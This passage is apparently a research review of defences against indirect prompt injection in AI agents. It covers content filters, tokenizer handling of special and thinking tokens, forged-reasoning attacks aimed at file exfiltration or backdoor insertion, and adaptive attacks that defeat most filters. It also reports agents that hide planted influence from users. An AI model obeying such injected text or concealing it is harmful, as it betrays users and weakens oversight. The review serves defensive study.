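| Qwen3-32B | 29.8% / 0.1% | 83.5% / 45.4% |

The order of the modules also affects utility, which fell to 37.1% for Qwen3-32B when CheckTool ran first. Yu and colleagues found that models that reasoned more were better at extracting data but more likely to mistake normal data for an attempt to trigger a tool. The best compromise for Qwen3-32B was ParseData alone with access to the whole conversation, which kept utility at 72.2% and reduced the average attack success rate from 10.3% without a defence to 0.7%. Both averages are low partly because they include runs without any attack.

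### Cleaning everything or cleaning when it matters

Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, tried the simplest possible content filter, which needs no training. They gave an ordinary language model the user's task and each tool result, and asked it to rewrite the result without anything suspicious. They call this a tool-output firewall because it sits between the tools and the agent. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, it cut the attack success rate from 57.7% to zero, while utility without attacks fell from 83.0% to 74.1%. (The same model's undefended scores differ from those in the DataFilter study because the two teams ran the tests separately.)

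A widely used detector reduced utility much more, halving it to 41.5%, and still let through 8% of attacks. In a harder test that simulates customer service, the detector and the firewall both stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 7% of its tasks with the detector, compared with 59% with the firewall and 52% without a defence.

Bhagwatkar and colleagues report that their firewall had no false positives and missed under 0.5% of attacks. The claim of no false positives is hard to reconcile with their own review of the AgentDojo tasks that got worse. Nine tasks failed more often with the firewall in at least two of three runs without attacks. In two of these tasks, the firewall had deleted information that the agent needed, which is surely a false positive in practice. In the other seven, the information survived but the agent still failed. The researchers attribute these failures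 to the agent's own mistakes, although the rewritten wording might have contributed. The two utility figures each have a margin of more than five points, so part of the overall drop may be chance.

Running a filter on every tool result costs time and risks damaging honest text even when there is no attack. Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, therefore clean text only when it seems to be driving a risky action, such as sending a message or writing a file. When the agent proposes such an action Y, the software removes one piece X of the context C at a time and measures how much less likely the action becomes:

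Δ_X = log P(Y | C) − log P(Y | C without X)

Suppose an agent proposes an email with a probability of 0.8. If removing the user's request would lower the probability only to 0.7, the request's influence is log(0.8 / 0.7), or about 0.13. If removing a web page would lower it to 0.01, the page's influence is log(0.8 / 0.01), or about 4.4. The page has more influence than the request, so a second model cleans the page, and the agent chooses again. CausalArmor also hides any reasoning the agent wrote after reading the suspect text, because that reasoning might repeat the attacker's idea. Many commercial models don't provide the probabilities used in the formula, so a smaller open-weight model estimates them.

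Kim and colleagues tested this in a simulated shop on Gemini 3 Pro, which is much newer than GPT-4o. An attacking model could read the customer's conversation and plant text tailored to it in the product catalogue. Without a defence, 88.9% of attacks succeeded, so a recent model could still be very vulnerable to tailored injections. CausalArmor lowered the rate to 3.7%, while utility fell only from 73.6% to 71.0%. PiGuard, a detector, allowed 5.6% of attacks but cut utility to 55.1%. CausalArmor made the agent 38% slower, compared with 16% for PiGuard. The attacker tailored its text to the conversation, which is different from revising an attack to get past the defence.

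### How much do the standard tests prove?

Bhagwatkar and colleagues take their firewall's near-perfect scores partly as evidence that the tests are flawed. Many of the standard attacks use fixed phrases and conspicuous tags, which even an untrained filter can recognise. In AgentDojo, several injections also overwrite information that the user's task requires, such as the amount on a bill, so the agent fails the task even if it resists the injected command. When the researchers fixed these cases and some overly strict scoring rules, an undefended agent's utility under attack rose from 60.9% to 72.2%.

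They found a more serious flaw in Agent Security Bench, which forced the attacker's tools into the set available for each step, even if the agent hadn't selected them. When the agent could choose its own tools, the attack success rate without any defence fell from 73.6% to 9.3%. Most of the original successes came from the test's design, so a defence could have earned credit for stopping attacks that would have failed if the agent had chosen its own tools.

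*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent and more realistic benchmark. It gives agents 40 long software tasks in isolated computer environments, with commands planted in file names, documents, settings, archives and program output. Across 19 models tested without defences, an average of 19.6% of attacks succeeded. Newer models weren't reliably safer. The rate was 12.6% for GPT-5.4 but 41.9% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the highest. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate, 3.2%, but a spending cap had cut its runs short, and the researchers warn against reading the low rate as resistance.

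One comparison of defences used a selection of tasks and attacks on which undefended models did especially badly, with 58.2% of attacks succeeding. Two detectors, Llama Guard and Qwen Guard, lowered this only to about 44%. Both are general classifiers for unsafe chat, which may explain why they missed commands hidden in files. Paraphrasing lowered the average to about 42%, but made two of the five models slightly more vulnerable. Repeatedly reminding the model to follow only the user's task lowered it to 14.3%, although that changes the prompt instead of cleaning the data.

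These results suggest that weak sanitisers remain weak in realistic settings, but they provide little evidence about the best ones. The comparison didn't include DataFilter or PromptArmor, and only one of its five models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, dates from 2026. The percentages are also rough because another language model, GPT-4o-mini, judged whether each attack succeeded. On a sample weighted towards difficult cases, it missed 24 of the 60 successes that human reviewers identified.

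### False alarms when attacks are rare

Attacks are far more common in benchmarks than in ordinary use. AgentDojo has 949 attack cases and 97 tasks without an attack, whereas most documents a real agent reads are presumably harmless. A low false-positive rate therefore matters more in ordinary use than it does in benchmark scores.

Suppose an agent reads 10,000 documents, 10 of which contain an injection. A filter catches 90% of the injections and wrongly alters 1% of the clean documents. These numbers are invented, but a filter with such rates would score very well on a standard test.

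- injections caught: 10 × 0.90 = 9
- clean documents altered: 9,990 × 0.01 ≈ 100

The filter has changed about 109 documents, and only 9 of them, or roughly 8%, contained an injection. For at least half of the changed documents to contain one, the filter would have to change fewer than one clean document in a thousand.

The harm from false alarms depends on what the sanitiser does after one. Blocking 100 clean documents could make 100 tasks fail. Deleting one sentence from each might do no harm, or might remove the figure the user wanted. The risk also grows as a task involves more documents. At a 1% false-alarm rate, an agent that reads 20 clean documents has an 18% chance (1 − 0.99²⁰) of having at least one wrongly flagged.

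The usual tests are too small to measure such rates. A filter that spoils one clean task in a hundred would still have a 38% chance of spoiling none of AgentDojo's 97 tasks. Selective cleaning should spoil fewer tasks because most clean documents would never go through the filter, though the check that triggers the filter can raise false alarms.

### What if the planted text isn't a command?

Most of these filters look for commands. Wang and colleagues designed DataFilter assuming that prompt injections "are all commanded by imperative sentences". PISanitizer looks for text that a model obeys, and SONAR looks for sentences that conflict with the request or sound like orders. CheckTool and CausalArmor respond to text that triggers an action. The AgentDojo and InjecAgent tests likewise score the agent's actions.

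Forged reasoning and false criteria don't have to contain a command, and we mostly have to infer how these filters would handle them. Forged reasoning may be easier to filter than false criteria. In the web-page attack by Ye and colleagues, the forged paragraph came with a separate command, so deleting the command might have been enough. DataFilter is also instructed to remove irrelevant material, and a paragraph about uploading files is irrelevant to an encyclopedia article. Forged reasoning that stays on the page's subject but reaches a false conclusion would be much harder for the filter to detect.

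False criteria are probably harder to filter out. A planted statement that only emails with links count as spam is relevant to the user's request, doesn't contradict it and gives no order. DataFilter might therefore keep it, and SONAR's contradiction score would probably be low. If the spam verdict involves no tool call, CheckTool would pass the email and CausalArmor would never run its check. A filter could still weaken the attack by deleting the accompanying request to reason step by step, but that might not be enough. Liu and colleagues found that the false criteria alone still flipped nearly half of Gemma's correct spam verdicts.

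Extraction has a similar gap, which Yu and colleagues acknowledge. If a user asks an agent to pay a doctor and an outsider has planted a false email address for that doctor, their defence would let the address through, because it has the right format and the agent calls only the tools it was meant to call. They didn't test such attacks because AgentDojo concentrates on unauthorised actions. Most of the planted false answers in *PIArena* still succeeded against DataFilter and PISanitizer, which is some direct evidence that the gap is real. Those answers were false facts, however, and a filter might do better or worse against false rules.

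## Is it enough to remove reasoning tags from the input?

Many reasoning models put thinking tags around their chain of thought, and an attacker can wrap forged reasoning in copies of these tags. The simplest sanitiser for forged reasoning removes only the copied tags from untrusted text. Unlike a content filter, it doesn't have to judge what a passage means. It can still fail because it may miss some tags, or because the forged reasoning may work without them.

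### One marker, two encodings

Thinking tags can control whether a model reasons. According to Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3’s Chat Template Teaches Us*, the software turns off reasoning in the open-weight Qwen3 models by writing an opening and a closing thinking tag with nothing between them. The model then goes straight to its answer.

Before a model reads any text, a program called a tokenizer converts it to tokens. If the text contains the characters of a marker, the tokenizer can convert them to the one special token that the developers reserved for that marker, or to several ordinary tokens. *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens* (Willison, 2024) gives an example from Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model. The marker for the assistant's turn can become either the special token 32001 or six ordinary tokens, and the two versions look identical in a log.

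Willison was relaying a warning from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who compared the first behaviour to the flaw behind SQL injection. If the tokenizer always encodes markers in untrusted text as ordinary text, nobody can create a special token by typing its marker.

Hugging Face's Transformers library has a setting for this, `split_special_tokens`, which the *Tokenizer* documentation lists as off by default. When it is on, the tokenizer splits a typed marker into ordinary pieces instead of keeping it whole.

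Mistral AI instead uses markers that exist only as token numbers, with no text that a user could type to produce them, as its *Control Tokens* describes. Mistral AI's *Demystifying Mistral's Instruct Tokenization & Chat Templates* explains that the company's own software converts a request directly into numbers, whereas Transformers first assembles one long string. A typed marker can regain its special meaning when the tokenizer reads that string, so the protection depends on which software runs the model.

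### Markers that the setting misses

The `split_special_tokens` setting affects only the structural tokens that a model's configuration file labels "special". On Qwen3-8B, the thinking tags and tool markers don't have that label. A developer who turns the setting on gets no error message, but the tags and markers still reach the model as single tokens.

In *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) checked the 400 most downloaded chat models on Hugging Face that met their technical requirements. These models share 67 tokenizer configurations. In 33 of those configurations, used by 255 models, the setting misses at least one tool or thinking marker that an outsider could type. DeepSeek-V3.1 has 13 such markers, while Llama-3.1 and gpt-oss have none.

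*Nameless Tokenization* (Yang, Jang and Lim, 2026) found much the same in 256 tokenizers. By default, all of them turned at least one typed marker into a special token. With the setting on, 56.6% still did, including 85% of Qwen's tokenizers but none of those from Meta, Google or OpenAI. Thinking tags were among the most common markers still converted.

Both teams built encoders that close the gap. Zhan and colleagues tokenize the trusted and untrusted parts of the prompt separately, using a tokenizer without the marker-recognition step for the untrusted part. This changed none of the tokens in 545 ordinary tool outputs from AgentDojo. They warn against calling the tokenizer's core directly, which seems to work on markers but loses leading spaces and emoji.

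### What the special token adds

Zhan and colleagues also measured how much an attacker gains when a forged marker becomes a special token. They used InjecAgent, in which an agent reads a poisoned tool result and the attack succeeds if the agent calls the attacker's tool. The planted text closed the tool result, opened a fake system message containing the command, and then opened a fake user message. The researchers varied only the encoding of this text.

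Spelling out the markers also lengthens the prompt by 7 to 33 tokens, which could affect the model by itself. A control version therefore kept the special tokens but split ordinary words elsewhere in the tool result until the lengths matched. The value of the special tokens is the difference between the two attack success rates (ASR):

Δ = ASR(special tokens, matched length) − ASR(ordinary tokens)

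These are the results for commands to take a harmful action, with 400 cases per model. The last column shows the results with plain labels such as "System:" in place of the markers.

| Model | Special tokens | Ordinary tokens | Plain labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.8% | 39.7% | 51.6% |
| GLM-4.5 | 71.1% | 11.1% | 0.0% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 84.8% | 26.2% | 31.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 83.4% | 75.3% | 20.4% |

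On the first three models, Δ was close to 60 percentage points. On Qwen3-8B it was only 8, apparently because the model could infer from the spelled-out text that a new message was supposed to have begun. When the researchers turned off its reasoning, success with ordinary tokens fell to about 36%, while success with special tokens rose slightly. So on this model, much of the success with ordinary tokens depended on the chain of thought.

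The main tests used markers that the `split_special_tokens` option does cover. When the forged block contained only tool markers that the option misses, the attack was weaker overall, but special tokens still added 9 to 20 points on the four models tested. Zhan and colleagues didn't test thinking tags alone, so these figures show the effect of structural tokens in general.

When the markers are spelled out, attackers can also replace them with similar tokens. A model stores a list of numbers for each token, and some ordinary tokens have numbers close to those of a special token. On three of the four models, replacing the markers with these ordinary tokens restored the attack to almost full strength. On Llama-3.1, for example, it succeeded 92% of the time.

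### Deleting a marker can make things worse

A sanitiser can also delete markers, replace them with a placeholder, or swap their characters for lookalikes. Yang and colleagues compared these methods with spelling the markers out in ordinary tokens. They put the untrusted text in the user's message and averaged success over five models, except for the forged tool result, which only two of the models' formats allow.

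| Attack | No defence | Delete | Placeholder | Lookalikes | Ordinary tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command without markers | 62.5% | 62.2% | 62.2% | 62.3% | 62.4% |
| Forged user message | 99.9% | 74.6% | 77.8% | 94.7% | 92.8% |
| Forged system message | 46.9% | 64.5% | 61.8% | 59.7% | 68.0% |
| Forged tool result | 33.1% | 34.0% | 64.4% | 23.8% | 7.4% |

All four methods made the forged system message more successful on average. On Gemma-4-31B, deleting the markers raised its success rate from 9% to 56%. Without working markers, the command becomes part of the user's real message instead of a separate fake one, which may be why the model obeys it more often.

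Spelling out the markers made little difference to the forged user message in the tests by Yang and colleagues, but it had a large effect in those by Zhan and colleagues. Both studies tested Llama-3.1-8B, so the choice of models doesn't fully explain the difference. One likely reason is that Yang and colleagues put the attack inside a user message, which the model already tends to obey. When they added a warning to the system prompt that the user's message was only data, plain commands succeeded 4% of the time on Llama, but the forged user message still succeeded 98% of the time. Spelling out its markers as well cut this to 50%. Removing markers seems to help most when something else, such as a warning, already makes the model less likely to follow the text.

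Deleting markers also damages legitimate documents that discuss them, such as bug reports and technical guides. Yang and colleagues asked models to copy, count or redact markers in short transcripts. The models were right 60% of the time when the tokenizer encoded the markers as ordinary text, but only 2% after deletion. With no defence they were right only 8.5% of the time, because copying a special token can end the model's reply. None of the methods changed accuracy on ordinary tasks much.

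### Escaping in prompt templates

The escaping built into template software may protect a prompt less than some developers assume. Handlebars, a common tool for filling text into templates, escapes characters that have a special meaning in HTML. *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts* (Rashidi, 2026) tested whether this also protects a prompt. The escaping rewrites angle brackets but not square brackets, colons or the hash signs used for headings, so it breaks Llama 3-style markers but leaves labels such as "Human:" untouched.

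Rashidi ran 5,760 trials on four models. On GPT-4o mini, escaping reduced the success rate of attacks that replaced the user's task from 68% to 54%. The rate for attacks with Llama 3 markers fell from 56% to 12%, but attacks with "Human:" labels succeeded every time with or without escaping. About 95% of the attacks succeeded on GPT-4.1 mini either way, and none succeeded on Claude Haiku 4.5, so the choice of model mattered far more than the escaping.

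These markers reached the models as plain text, and Rashidi expects escaping to make a bigger difference where software would turn them into special tokens. The trials didn't include thinking tags. These tags usually have angle brackets, so Handlebars would break them too, but only by coincidence.

### Thinking tags in 6,000 direct attacks

The most direct evidence on thinking tags comes from *I Think, Therefore I Attack* (Illendula, Livingston and colleagues, 2026), a pair of studies from the University of Texas at Austin. The first study compared the same forged thoughts with and without tags, but the attacker was the user, so it didn't test indirect injection.

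The researchers gave each model a made-up database of 150 bank customers and told it not to share personal details. They then sent 100 short attacks, each containing a forged thought and a request for the data. Some of the thoughts contained a false claim that the model had already checked the user's identity, and others contained made-up records of earlier approval. The researchers ran each attack ten times for every combination of three models and two tag conditions, making 6,000 runs. A run counted as a leak if any complete value from the database appeared in the model's answer or chain of thought.

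| Model | Leaks without tags | Leaks with tags |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 3.8% | 13.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 9.8% | 13.5% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 11.8% | 10.6% |

Tags more than tripled the leak rate on GLM-5.3-Flash but made no clear difference on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. The result for Qwen3.8-27B is harder to judge. Each percentage covers 1,000 runs, but these repeated only 100 attacks, so the gap is less certain than the number of runs suggests.

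About a fifth of all leaks appeared only in the chain of thought, where a filter that checks just the final answer would miss them. Illendula and colleagues warn that removing tags can move leaks there, because the share of such leaks was higher without tags. But the percentages imply that the number of such leaks fell on GLM-5.3-Flash, from about 19 to 11. On Qwen3.8-27B it rose from about 18 to 33, so the warning holds for that model.

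### Forged thoughts in a business document

The second study tested indirect injection. An agent with a command line had to summarise a business document in which the researchers had planted one of two attacks. One was meant to make the agent open a connection that let an outsider read secret files. The other was meant to make it add a backdoor to a software project and upload the result. An attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out all of it, which a person checked by reading every transcript.

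The researchers made three versions of each attack. The first was an ordinary request, presented as a security exercise. For the second, they gave the target model that request openly, recorded its chain of thought, and planted the recording in the document. The third used a recording from the other model in the study. They ran every version 50 times with thinking tags and 50 times without, for a total of 1,200 runs.

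| Target and planted text | Secret files: tags / no tags | Backdoor: tags / no tags |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5, own reasoning | 42% / 8% | 50% / 10% |
| MiniMax-M2.5, GLM's reasoning | 20% / 6% | 14% / 2% |
| MiniMax-M2.5, ordinary request | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| GLM-5.2, own reasoning | 16% / 2% | 0% / 0% |
| GLM-5.2, MiniMax's reasoning | 0% / 0% | 2% / 0% |
| GLM-5.2, ordinary request | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

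The ordinary request failed in all 400 runs, including the 200 with thinking tags around it. On MiniMax-M2.5, the tags therefore did not help the ordinary request, but they made text that read like reasoning succeed about five times as often.

The agents also often failed to warn the user. When the planted text read like their own reasoning, their final answers didn't mention it in 40–71% of runs on MiniMax-M2.5 and 90–100% on GLM-5.2. When it was an ordinary request, they failed to mention it in at most 18% of runs. These figures include runs in which the attack failed, so an agent that didn't mention the text hadn't necessarily obeyed it.

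According to the paper's abstract, thinking tags make agents less likely to disclose the injection, but this was true for MiniMax's reasoning and not for GLM's. With MiniMax's reasoning, the effect was especially strong on GLM-5.2. In the secret-files task, it failed to mention the injection in 92% of runs with tags and 22% without. With GLM's reasoning, tags made almost no difference on GLM-5.2, and MiniMax-M2.5 was slightly more likely to mention the injection when tags were present.

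In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers wrote directly into DeepSeek-R1's chain of thought that it had decided to leave Abraham Lincoln off a list. The model continued as if the decision were its own and didn't tell the user about it.

### Is tag removal worth doing?

On MiniMax-M2.5, attacks written in the model's own style succeeded about four fifths less often without reasoning tags. That is a large gain for a simple measure, but Illendula and colleagues call tag removal unreliable because some attacks still worked. Tag removal is therefore useful alongside other defences but not enough on its own.

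An 8% success rate is still dangerous if the attacker gets many chances. If ten agents read the same document and each had an independent 8% chance of obeying, the chance that at least one did would be 57%. If each had a 42% chance, it would be over 99%. The 8% figure is uncertain because it comes from only four successes in 50 runs. The true rate could plausibly be from 3% to 19%.

The study compared attacks written with and without tags, but didn't run a sanitiser on tagged text. A real sanitiser might miss tag variants or leave fragments. Yang and colleagues found that filters with a list of known markers stopped all 16,415 altered markers in their tests, so a careful implementation may come close to removing every tag.

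### Does style matter more than tags?

Ye and colleagues concluded that style matters more than tags, because forged reasoning worked without tags and lost most of its effect when they rewrote it in plain prose. The fivefold effect of tags on MiniMax-M2.5 does not necessarily contradict this, because the two studies mostly examined different tags. Ye and colleagues tested whether a genuine tag around the whole text, such as the tool tag, stops a model from trusting its contents. Illendula and colleagues tested whether a fake thinking tag inside that text makes it more convincing. A model could ignore the genuine tag and still respond to the fake one.

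Ye and colleagues found that deleting the thinking tags from gpt-oss-20b's real reasoning barely changed how strongly the model represented it as its own, which is in some tension with the MiniMax-M2.5 result. The style of the reasoning may already have pushed that measure close to its maximum, or MiniMax-M2.5 may rely more on tags. The measure may also be a poor guide to what a model does, as *CounterSteer* found for a related measure on Qwen3-30B.

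Illendula and colleagues acknowledge another problem with their comparison. The planted recordings contained both the target's style and its plan for carrying out the attack. MiniMax-M2.5 may have followed them because the text matched its style, because the plan suited it, or both. GLM's recordings worked less well on it, but they differed in both style and plan.

An experiment that varied each factor separately could settle this. Researchers would take one model and one task and combine:

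- three styles: the target's own reasoning, another model's reasoning and plain prose
- two plans: the target's and another model's
- three kinds of thinking tag: none, a tag in ordinary tokens and a tag as a special token

If the plan matters most, its plain-prose version should work nearly as well as the original. If style matters most, rewriting the text should make the attack fail whichever tag is used. A large gap between the two encodings of the same tag would show that the tokenizer deserves more attention than the wording. The researchers would need about 250 runs for each of the 18 combinations, five times as many as in the Texas study, to reliably tell an 8% success rate from a 16% one.

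### A classifier for reasoning-style text

Since removing tags leaves the style intact, Illendula and colleagues propose a classifier that flags untrusted text written like the deployed model's chain of thought, but they haven't built one. The earlier rewriting experiment gives the idea some support, because it suggests that attacks would be much weaker if a classifier forced attackers to write plainly.

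The main difficulty is that honest documents can also read like a model's reasoning. A classifier might flag:

- research papers and bug reports that quote a model's chain of thought
- worked solutions to maths problems, with false starts and corrections
- a colleague's notes that weigh up a decision in the first person
- output from another AI agent working on the same project
- notes that the agent saved earlier and now needs to read again

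The last two would be a particular problem for systems where agents share work or keep a memory. A classifier couldn't use style alone to tell the agent's real notes from a good imitation, so the software would also have to record who wrote each file.

The classifier would also need to recognise more than one style, because GLM's reasoning succeeded on MiniMax-M2.5 in up to 20% of runs. Covering every popular model's style would fix this but would probably cause more false alarms, and developers would have to retrain the classifier as models changed.

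Ye and colleagues suggest another way to detect forgeries: checking whether the model internally represents a piece of tool output as something else. This requires access to the model's internals, and early results are modest. Gupta and Tembey adapted the role probes to detect text that the model represented as a system message. Across all attacks, successful and failed, the probe separated injected from harmless inputs with an AUROC of 0.71 on Qwen3.6-35B and 0.77 on Gemma-4-26B. The probe wasn't built to detect forged reasoning, so one that was might do better or worse.

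A fair test of the proposed classifier would use pairs of texts that make the same argument, one in the model's reasoning style and one in plain prose. Otherwise the classifier might learn to recognise the subject or length of the attacks instead of their style. The test should also include many honest documents like those in the list, since ordinary web pages would make the task look too easy.

How the sanitiser handles flagged text also matters. Blocking a bug report because it quotes a model's reasoning could leave the agent unable to fix the bug. Rewriting the passage in plain prose would keep more of its content, but the paraphrasing model might obey the planted text. Rewriting would also preserve a false rule or price, which can mislead a model without sounding like reasoning.

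## Do filters hold against attackers who adapt to them?

Most filters tested against a determined, informed attacker have failed. DataFilter, for example, stopped nearly all of AgentDojo's standard attacks but let through 83% of attacks when an automated search could keep rewriting them. PISanitizer and SONAR resisted their developers' own adaptive attacks, but those attacks were weaker than the search that beat DataFilter.

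### Why a fixed test flatters a filter

A static test measures how often a filter fails, on average, against texts that someone chose in advance. If s(a) is the chance that attack text a gets past the filter and succeeds, a test with n texts measures

(s(a₁) + s(a₂) + … + s(aₙ)) / n

An attacker who can try different texts cares only about the maximum of s(a) over all the texts they have the resources to try. A filter that recognises phrases shared by the test texts can bring their average s(a) close to zero while barely changing that maximum.

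Undefended models can also look safe when they are tested only against fixed attacks. In tests by Nasr and colleagues, AgentDojo's "important instructions" attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even without a filter. When their search could revise the attack, the revised versions succeeded in 75% of cases.

Image-classifier research went through a similar period, when people kept publishing defences that others soon broke with variants of known attacks. Nasr and colleagues think tests of language-model defences are now worse than tests of image-classifier defences were ten years ago. Many tests reuse old attack texts, and others run a general-purpose attack algorithm without adapting it to the defence.

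### How an adaptive test works

The designers of an adaptive test have to decide what the attacker knows, what feedback the attacker gets and how many attempts the attacker can make. Knowledge can range from the model's weights to nothing but its final output. Feedback might include a detector's confidence score, the agent's tool calls, or only whether the attack worked. The attack then runs in a loop:

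1. Propose some attack texts.
2. Run them against the defended system and score the results.
3. Keep the most promising texts.
4. Use them to guide the next proposals.

In the search by Nasr and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote eight new texts at a time, and another model scored each attempt from 1 to 10. The scores separated near misses from hopeless attempts, which a record of only success or failure could not do. The search could use up to 800 queries per case.

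For some defences, the team instead used reinforcement learning, which updates the attacking model's weights to favour texts that score well. They gave this model the methods section of the defence's paper. Because an attacking model can exploit flaws in automated scoring, the team checked the successful attacks by hand. Against StruQ, for example, the model learned to raise its score by repeating a string many times, which showed nothing about the defence.

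### Twelve defences under attack

Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defences, ten against prompt injection and two against jailbreaks. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

Four of the 12 were detectors. The table shows how often the search succeeded on 80 AgentDojo cases for each model that ran the agent. MetaSecAlign is a version of Llama-3.3 trained to resist injections.

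| Detector | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 Mini | Llama-3.3 70B | MetaSecAlign 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 75% | 100% | 96% |
| Protect AI | 90% | 81% | 94% | 94% |
| PromptGuard | 94% | 75% | 99% | 95% |
| Model Armor (Google) | 90% | 56% | 82% | 82% |
| PIGuard | 71% | 49% | 61% | 64% |

PIGuard resisted attacks best on every model, and Model Armor helped noticeably on three of the four. PromptGuard made almost no difference. The Protect AI row is not strictly comparable with the others, because the team left out attack tasks that this detector made impossible by deleting the secret the attacker wanted. This may be why its rate on GPT-5 Mini is higher than with no detector.

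PIGuard's resistance to attacks came with a drop in the Gemini agent's utility from 74% to 39%, so the agent failed at many ordinary tasks. Nasr and colleagues doubt that PIGuard would keep its advantage if it were tuned to raise fewer false alarms. Protect AI cut utility just as much and still let through 90% of attacks.

The detectors slowed the attacker down. On Gemini, among searches that succeeded, the median number of queries before the first success was 13 without a detector and between 21 and 46 with one. The extra queries are a small obstacle for an automated attacker.

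Many of the successful attack texts read like routine office notes and presented the attacker's action as a normal step in the user's task. According to Nasr and colleagues, a detector couldn't flag such texts without also flagging many legitimate notes.

DataSentinel gives each input to a deliberately vulnerable model and flags the input if the model fails to repeat a secret code. The reinforcement-learning attack found texts that let the vulnerable model repeat the code but still made the main model do the attacker's task. The main model did that task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defence.

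The team also ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants wrote injections for AgentDojo tasks and could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it read them. In each of the 29 scenarios that the contest shared with the automated search, at least one participant beat the defence, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. This comparison favours the humans, since many people attacked each scenario but the search ran only once. The best individual who tried all 29 scenarios succeeded in 75%.

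### DataFilter's two adaptive tests

Wang and colleagues tested DataFilter against two kinds of adaptive attack. For the first, they wrote several texts addressed to the filter itself, to get it to pass on the injected command as clean data. On AgentDojo, these attacks succeeded 15.7% of the time without the filter and never with it. On a set of ordinary instructions, the filter lowered the attacks' success rate from 72.2% to 1.0% with GPT-4o and from 77.6% to 0.3% with a small Llama model.

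The second test used the search that had broken the other defences, and a co-author of that study supplied the results.

| Defence | Attack success | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 74.2% |
| PromptGuard | 94% | 72.2% |
| PromptArmor | 93% | 66.0% |
| DataFilter | 83% | 76.3% |

DataFilter did best, but it still failed in about five cases out of six. If this test used the same 80 cases as the original study, DataFilter's lead over PromptArmor is about eight cases, so some of it could be chance. As with the detectors, some successful attacks were disguised as a necessary step in the user's task. DataFilter is naturally vulnerable to this because its developers trained it to keep whatever the task needs.

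Both tests were adaptive in that the attacker knew about the filter, but only the search got feedback and could revise its text after every failure. The researchers wrote the other attacks by hand once and picked one at random for each case. The tests also seem to have used different models. The hand-written AgentDojo attacks targeted GPT-4o, while the undefended scores in the table match those for Gemini 2.5 Pro in the original study. The difference in models is unlikely to explain a gap between 0% and 83%, but it means feedback may not account for all of it.

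### Attacks that escalate in stages

Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested PromptArmor and their own tool-output firewall with attacks in three stages, moving to the next stage only when the previous one failed. The first stage used a standard AgentDojo attack. The second used seven templates that disguised the command as harmless background information, sometimes next to an obvious decoy for the filter to delete. In the third, a language model with information about the defence revised its attack for up to ten rounds. The tests covered AgentDojo's tasks on Slack, a workplace chat service.

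| Defence | Stage 1 | Added by stage 2 | Added by stage 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 8.0% | 64.0% | 3.5% | 75.5% |
| Tool-output firewall | 0.0% | 12.5% | 17.5% | 30.0% |

Fixed templates caused nearly all of PromptArmor's failures, so most of the attacks that beat it didn't need feedback. Bhagwatkar and colleagues suggest that the firewall did better because it rewrites the whole tool result, while PromptArmor has to find the injection and cut it out.

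The third stage looks more effective against the firewall partly because more cases were left to attack. It broke about 20% of the firewall's remaining cases and 12.5% of PromptArmor's.

According to the paper's abstract, the firewall achieves "perfect security" on public benchmarks, but 30% of attacks succeeded in the paper's harder test. A longer search would probably have found more successful attacks. PromptArmor failed 75.5% of the time in this test and 93% in the test by Wang and colleagues. The attacker in the Wang test had a much larger budget, but the tasks also differed.

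### Attackers with access to the weights

*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight defences against an attacker with full access to both the agent's model and the defence. (This is a different team from the Zhan and colleagues who studied special tokens.) The defences included two detectors, a paraphraser and a filter that flags text to which a language model assigns a low probability. Each of the eight failed more than half the time.

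The attacks added a string of tokens to the planted command. With access to the weights, the attacker can calculate which token changes make the desired output more likely. To beat a detector as well, the attacker minimises a combined loss:

L = α × L_attack + (1 − α) × L_detect

L_attack is small when the agent is likely to obey, L_detect is small when the detector is likely to classify the text as clean, and α sets the balance between them. One detector caught 61% of the attacks before this optimisation, but afterwards it caught only 1% of those aimed at one agent and 10% of those aimed at the other. The attacker also optimised a second string that made the paraphraser reproduce the harmful text almost unchanged.

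These tests used only 100 cases from InjecAgent and two small models, Vicuna-7B and Llama3-8B. The Llama agent obeyed 9% of the original attacks with no defence but more than half of the optimised ones with a defence. The optimised strings made the attacks much stronger, so this difference doesn't show that the defences made the agent more vulnerable.

### Two filters that resisted

Geng and colleagues argue that PISanitizer puts attackers in a dilemma, because the more compelling an injection is, the easier it should be to find. They tried six adaptive attacks on a task that requires combining several documents. Four were hand-written, with tricks such as repeating the command or telling the small model to stay inactive. The other two used 500 optimisation steps to find a string that would reduce the small model's attention to the command. These attacks succeeded 35–82% of the time without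 the filter and 0–4% with it.

SONAR also held up well against adaptive attacks. Datta and colleagues optimised strings to hide the contradiction between an injected sentence and the user's request. They also tried repeating the command and splitting it up among harmless sentences. None of these attacks succeeded more than 2.4% of the time, or about 5 in 208 cases. However, splitting up the command reduced the share of outputs that attempted the user's task from 82–89% to 67–69%. The researchers attribute this drop to the added sentences garbling the text, but it might be enough for an attacker who only wants to disrupt the task.

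The attackers in these tests, however, were much weaker than the search that beat DataFilter:

| Filter | Attacker | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| DataFilter | Hand-written texts, no feedback | 0–1% |
| DataFilter | Automated search | 83% |
| PISanitizer | Four hand-written attacks, two optimised | 0–4% |
| SONAR | Two hand-written attacks, one optimised | 0–2.4% |

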